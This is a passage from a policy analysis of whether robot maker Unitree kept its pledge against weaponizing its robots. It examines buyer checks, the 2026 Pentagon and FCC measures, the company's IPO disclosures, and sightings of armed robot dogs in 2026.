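| Ordinary retail purchase | A name and payment details at most | The serial number on a shop order, or a receipt from a soldier or unit | Go2s on open sale, but no known receipt |

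A serial number would be the most useful clue if Unitree keeps records linking each robot to its first sale. Outsiders would need both the number and the sales record, and television footage rarely shows even the number. Messages between Unitree and the buyer would then show whether the company knew what the robot was for.

Timing can also help show where a robot came from, since one that appears with troops before it goes on sale cannot have come from a shop. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W had surfaced in military drills weeks before the model's launch. If that identification is right, which nobody has confirmed, the army or someone working with it had early access. Quantity matters as well. One or two robots for a film shoot could come from anywhere, but a unit with hundreds would need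 a steady supply of batteries, parts and repairs.

The Go2 in the April 2025 video seems more likely to have come from a retail purchase or a transfer than from a knowing sale, because both were so easy. The Chongqing robots may well have belonged to the college. Neither conclusion is certain without sales records.

### From the shop to the unit

An officer in a PLA training unit who wanted a Go2 and had about $1,600 to spend could go to Unitree's own shop in Wangfujing, a Beijing shopping district, where customers can order at the counter or online. Beijing Municipal Government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* gives the price of a Go1 or Go2 there as 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. Unitree would be the seller, so it could not blame a reseller.

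Sales staff could ask a military officer what the robot is for and request an identity document, but the officer could say it is a present for a child or send a relative to buy it. Customer review at the counter would therefore stop only soldiers who answered honestly or came without a prepared story.

Unitree's sales volume is a weaker excuse for not checking buyers than it seems. The company sold 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, according to company filings that Martina cites, and 33,294 from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). A half-hour check for each robot sold in 2025 would have taken 9,000 hours, about a year's work for five people, which Unitree could afford. But military buyers would be so rare that they would be hard to pick out. If ten of the 18,000 robots went to people who meant to arm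 them, and the check wrongly flagged one honest buyer in a hundred, Unitree would suspect about 180 innocent customers and at most ten guilty ones.

Contract terms would not stop the officer either, since someone who lies about a robot's purpose would also sign a false promise about its use. Unitree would be unlikely to sue an army unit in a Chinese court. A clear ban on adding weapons, or reselling to anyone who plans to, would still give Unitree grounds to refuse service later. The ban would matter more for dealers, because they have a business to lose.

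The officer then takes the robot to the unit, where no one at Unitree can see it. The company could require each new owner to register before the robot would work. Unitree would then learn of the transfer if the unit registered, but the unit could keep using the officer's account instead.

A technical lock against weapons would have to recognise when a technician had bolted on a rifle with its own remote trigger, and the robot's software has no simple way to do this. A rifle weighs about as much as a parcel, and the trigger does not have to connect to the robot. Software might detect the recoil from the sudden load on the legs, but a stumble or a kick could look similar, and the rifle would already have fired.

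A remote lock on a particular robot is more realistic. According to the House committee, about 1,900 robots were connected to the Go1's hidden remote-access service, which Unitree described to TechBullion in *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* as a third-party cloud service. Anyone with the key could view the robots' cameras and log in to their systems. With a similar but better protected service, Unitree could presumably disable a Go2 if it knew the serial number. The PLA could defeat such a lock by keeping the robot offline or replacing its control software. The lock would also be a security problem for every other buyer. The House committee called remote access perhaps the most urgent risk from Unitree's robots, so using it to help enforce the pledge would strengthen the American case against the company.

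Once a robot appears on film, Unitree could withhold repairs, parts and updates, but only if it knew which robot or military unit to refuse. A unit with a Go2 might just buy another. Ten would cost $16,000, less than many armies would spend on a vehicle.

Refusing sales and support would have more effect on people who arm robots openly. The House committee's letter lists an American reseller of Unitree robots that offered the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower. The press covered it in June 2023, eight months after the pledge, and it was still on the seller's website in March 2025. The Chongqing college also identified itself. Unitree could have asked both where they got their robots and refused them further sales and support, but it has not publicly said that it did.

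Large university orders are much easier for Unitree to check, because each comes from a single customer. In March 2025 Tongji University, which has bid for PLA contracts, bought $1.15 million worth of Unitree products, including ten humanoid robots. That is about the price of 700 Go2s, which Unitree might have sold to 700 different customers. A local news outlet called the purchase the largest single order by any university. Tongji said the robots were for research and student training, and there is no evidence that it armed them.

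Before accepting such an order, Unitree could ask which laboratory wants the robots, who is paying for the research and whether the army will take part. It could ban weapons and transfers in the contract, record every serial number, and provide later support only if the customer reports each year where the robots are. It could also check the public export control lists. For nearly 30 university customers over five years, this would be modest work. The "weapon science and technology" purchase is the sort of order such a review should catch.

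A university could still lie, and one working on a classified project might be forbidden to answer. Unitree could refuse to sell to any university that didn't answer, but that would be expensive. Research and education customers accounted for 73.6 percent of its humanoid robot revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to prospectus figures Sun cites. Some of China's best engineering schools do military work.

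## Government measures and further sightings in 2026

The pledge gave nobody the power to make Unitree check its customers more carefully, but the US government can restrict the company's access to American buyers. The Pentagon did so in June 2026, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, did so in July. The House committee had written to both in 2025.

### The Pentagon's list

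On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its Section 1260H list. US law requires the Pentagon to keep this list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The list grew from 134 to 188 entities, according to Shi's *How will the Pentagon’s expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi’s US visit?* The other additions included the e-commerce company Alibaba, the search engine company Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

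The law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains the legal test for listing. A company must do some commercial business and operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. It must also either have ties to the Chinese military, the security services or certain other government bodies, or be a "military-civil fusion" contributor to China's defence industry. Ties can mean ownership, control, affiliation or acting on such a body's behalf, even unofficially. Martina reported that the Pentagon called Unitree a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", so the Pentagon apparently relied on military-civil fusion rather than ties to the PLA.

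This is much easier to prove than a broken pledge. Unitree has no direct presence in the United States, but it sells there through licensed distributors, which presumably counts as operating indirectly. It could contribute to the defence industry just by selling unarmed robots to a university that does weapons research. The university customers that Kharon and the House committee found might therefore be enough to justify the listing, but they fall well short of proving that Unitree helped anyone arm a robot. Neither WilmerHale nor Martina reported what evidence the Pentagon used.

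The Pentagon had published a very similar list in February 2026 and deleted it immediately, without explanation. That version also included Unitree, according to Kharon. According to WilmerHale, the main difference was that the February list seemed to drop two Chinese memory chip makers that the June list kept. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon had doubts about listing Unitree.

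The listing has narrow direct effects and is not a sanction. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with Unitree or any company it controls. From 30 June 2027 it also may not sign contracts for goods that include Unitree's products, though it may still buy another company's product that contains Unitree parts. The US Army has ordered its Unitree robots from American distributors, so if those distributors are independent of Unitree, the Army could presumably still order a Go2 from one of them until June 2027. Neither ban applies to police forces, universities or private buyers.

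The listing could have further consequences for Unitree later. The president has to report to Congress within two years on whether any listed companies belong on a separate Treasury list of companies whose shares Americans cannot trade. The Pentagon also cannot give contracts to companies that use the same lobbyists as listed companies, so Unitree will probably find it harder to hire lobbyists in Washington.

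Newly listed companies can sue, and WilmerHale reported that several were considering it. A lawsuit by Unitree might make some of the Pentagon's evidence public, but the courts have generally deferred to the Pentagon on these listings.

Chinese officials defended the listed companies as a group. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said Beijing "firmly opposes the US overstretching the concept of national security". On 13 June the commerce ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the listings and threatened countermeasures. Its statement, which Beijing News reproduced in *美国防部将部分中企列入“中国军事企业清单” 商务部回应* (2026), did not discuss any company's conduct. Alibaba said there was no basis for its listing. Unitree does not seem to have responded publicly to its listing, and it did not answer Martina's questions in August.

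### The ban on new robot models

On 28 July the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. Robots with radios need FCC authorisation to be sold in the United States. New models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots can no longer get it unless they qualify for an exception or a conditional approval.

The ban does not affect models that already have authorisation. Unitree told investors that the authorised models include its main humanoid robots and the Go2, B2 and A2 robot dogs (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). Americans can therefore still buy a Go2, including those who want to mount a gun on it. Unitree also warned that the FCC might later revoke the existing authorisations.

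The commission cited national security, as AP reported in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). An FCC spokesperson told Martina that the commission was protecting Americans from foreign threats. The commission added power inverters, which convert electric current, in the same decision. Inverters are not used to carry weapons, so the commission was probably concerned about foreign control of connected equipment and dependence on Chinese suppliers. China's commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory and again threatened to retaliate.

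The ban applies to robots from every foreign country, whether or not their makers signed the pledge, although Reuters' sources expected the FCC to exempt many suppliers outside China. ANYbotics, a Swiss company that signed the pledge, would need an exemption for any new model it builds abroad. Ghost Robotics, which never signed and whose robot carried a rifle in 2021, is unaffected as long as it builds its robots in the United States.

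The Pentagon's test has nothing to do with the pledge either. Even if Unitree proved that it had never knowingly supplied the PLA and banned weapons use in every contract, the Pentagon could still keep it on the list for selling to defence-linked universities, and the FCC's measure would still cover its new models because they are foreign-made. Ending sales to those universities might help Unitree get off the Pentagon's list, but it would not change the FCC's treatment of its robots. The two measures therefore punish Unitree but give it little reason to keep its promise more carefully.

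### What Unitree told investors

Unitree was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai at the time and had to tell investors about serious risks. The May 2026 draft of its prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, lists 15 risk factors, ranging from the loss of engineers to exchange rates. None mentions military customers or people who arm the robots. Unitree described its typical customers as universities, research institutes and leading technology companies. It listed uses for its robot dogs such as research, industrial inspection and emergency rescue. Kharon, like Sun, found no reference to military applications in the prospectus.

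This omission is odd, because a company that believes third parties are arming its robots against its wishes has good reason to warn investors. Footage of the armed robots can lead governments to restrict its sales. By May, the House committee had already cited the armed robots in asking for restrictions, and the Pentagon had named Unitree in the withdrawn February list.

Unitree warned about American lists, but only as a trade problem. In the May draft, it wrote that the United States might put it on lists that restrict purchasing or technology exports. The updated prospectus of late July, as summarised in Yicai's *IPO前夕宇树科技提示美国市场风险* (2026), repeats the warning in almost the same words. The main change is that the United States might now "further" (进一步) list the company, which seems to be how Unitree adjusted the warning after the June listing.

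American customers are important to Unitree, but it could survive without them. They provided 13.3 percent of its revenue in 2025, down from 19.5 percent in 2024. Their share fell because Unitree's total revenue more than quadrupled, while its American revenue nearly tripled, to roughly 226 million yuan (about $33 million).

The restrictions did not deter investors. In early August Unitree set a share price that valued it at about 61 billion yuan, or $9 billion, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* (2026). It had earlier targeted a valuation of up to 50 billion yuan. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek was among the strategic investors.

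The new shareholders can't do much to make Unitree keep the pledge. Wang's shares carry extra votes, and after the offering he would still control up to 65 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary resolutions by himself. He could presumably also order stricter customer checks.

### The American buyers

The best-documented attempts by any army to buy Unitree robots are American. In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from laws favouring American-made products so that it could buy two Go2s. According to the procurement records Martina found, American companies did not make enough alternatives "of a satisfactory quality". Martina could not establish whether the Army bought the robots.

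The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, found spending records showing that between 2023 and late 2025 the Army agreed to buy four Unitree robot dogs from American distributors and set aside more than $60,000 for them. In a 2024 waiver request, the Army wrote that the robot moved very differently from others on the market and would suit the Army Research Laboratory's work. Nothing suggests that the laboratory planned to arm it.

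Unitree repeated its 2024 denial to The Wire China, saying that it had no business with military-affiliated parties. That could be literally true even though the US Army ordered its robots, because the Army dealt with distributors. But the Army's orders show that a distributor sometimes knows its customer is an army. Unitree licenses these distributors and could ask them who their military customers are.

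Low prices explain much of the demand. The police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree robot dog in 2025, and later bought two more for $4,625.50 each. Los Angeles acquired a Boston Dynamics robot in 2023 for $277,918. A Topeka police spokesman said other companies had a much better product but "we just could not afford them".

The US military also helped pay for the research behind Unitree's designs. Martina reported in August 2026 that the Army had funded University of Pennsylvania engineers who moved a robot's motors into its legs, and that an MIT laboratory with military funding had built on their work to make a robot called Mini Cheetah. One of Mini Cheetah's developers said the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched it almost "to the millimeter". The researchers had published their findings openly and Unitree did nothing underhanded in using them, so its use of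 the research has little bearing on whether it kept the pledge.

### Armed robots seen in 2026

Chinese troops kept training with armed robots in 2026, but many of the robots were not made by Unitree. On 26 March, CCTV broadcast footage of a "Robot Wolf" in a PLA urban warfare exercise. Kharon reported that this robot can carry miniature missiles and grenade launchers. CCTV said it could find and aim at targets by itself but a person would still decide whether to strike.

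Wuba Intelligent Technology makes the Robot Wolf. It is a subsidiary of an automation institute that belongs to China South Industries Group, a state-owned arms conglomerate that the Pentagon put on its list before it added Unitree. The "Machine Wolf" in the House committee's letter is probably another translation of the same Chinese name. People can easily confuse Wuba with Unitree because both make four-legged robots in Hangzhou. Wuba builds robots for the PLA and did not sign the pledge, so a Robot Wolf with a grenade launcher is not evidence against Unitree.

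The same nickname complicates the only 2026 sighting that a reporter has linked to a particular Unitree model, the armed AS2-W. Udinmwen called the AS2-W a robot wolf, and another company's robot could easily be mistaken for an unreleased Unitree model, especially if people call both wolves. Udinmwen also placed the drills in Mongolia, but the article's summary has "near Mongolia".

If Udinmwen is right, this is the most serious sighting so far, because someone at Unitree or one of its partners probably supplied the robot before its launch. A clear picture of the logo, or of the robot's body next to a production AS2-W, would do much to confirm or refute the identification. Without such a picture, this single identification is too weak to support an accusation against Unitree.

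Two later reports give more information about the PLA than about Unitree. In August, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed a video of army troops training with robot dogs and drones but did not name a manufacturer or a weapon. In November, a brigade of the PLA's 78th Group Army held a live-fire exercise with rifle-carrying robot dogs at an outdoor range. Soldiers controlled the robots remotely, according to China.com's *机器狗扛枪射击太帅了，机器狗扛枪实弹射击最新画面*.

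The November exercise suggests the PLA has moved closer to using such robots regularly. At Golden Dragon in 2024, Chinese troops were performing partly for foreign guests, and CCTV did not report whether the ammunition was live. A brigade practising with live rounds on a range looks more like ordinary training, although the army also publicised it. China.com did not name the robots' maker, so there is no more reason to attribute them to Unitree than there was for the robots filmed in November 2023.

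### The missing law and the other signatories

In 2022, the six signatories asked policymakers to prohibit the misuse of their robots. Four years later, no legislature is known to have banned people from arming general-purpose robots. Massachusetts has come closest. In May 2026, the state's House of Representatives passed the bill backed by Boston Dynamics, but there is no sign that it has since become law.

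The Massachusetts bill would change little for Unitree. It would stop a private owner in the state from mounting a rifle on a Go2, and would probably stop a shop from selling one with a flamethrower. It would not apply to Chinese soldiers, and its military exemption would probably cover a test like the one the Marines ran in California.

None of the other five signatories appears to have publicly challenged or disowned Unitree over the armed robots. Boston Dynamics did complain about Chinese competition at a congressional hearing in 2026, but according to Martina, its complaint was that low Chinese prices would drive American companies out of the market.

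The other signatories have some good reasons to keep quiet. They can't see Unitree's sales records, and an accusation from a competitor would look self-interested. By speaking up, Boston Dynamics would invite questions about the armed robot that its sister company, Hyundai Rotem, was developing. The signatories may have raised the matter with Unitree privately. But they could have publicly asked Unitree, without accusing it of anything, whether it had tried to find out who bought the B1 that Chinese troops armed in 2024.
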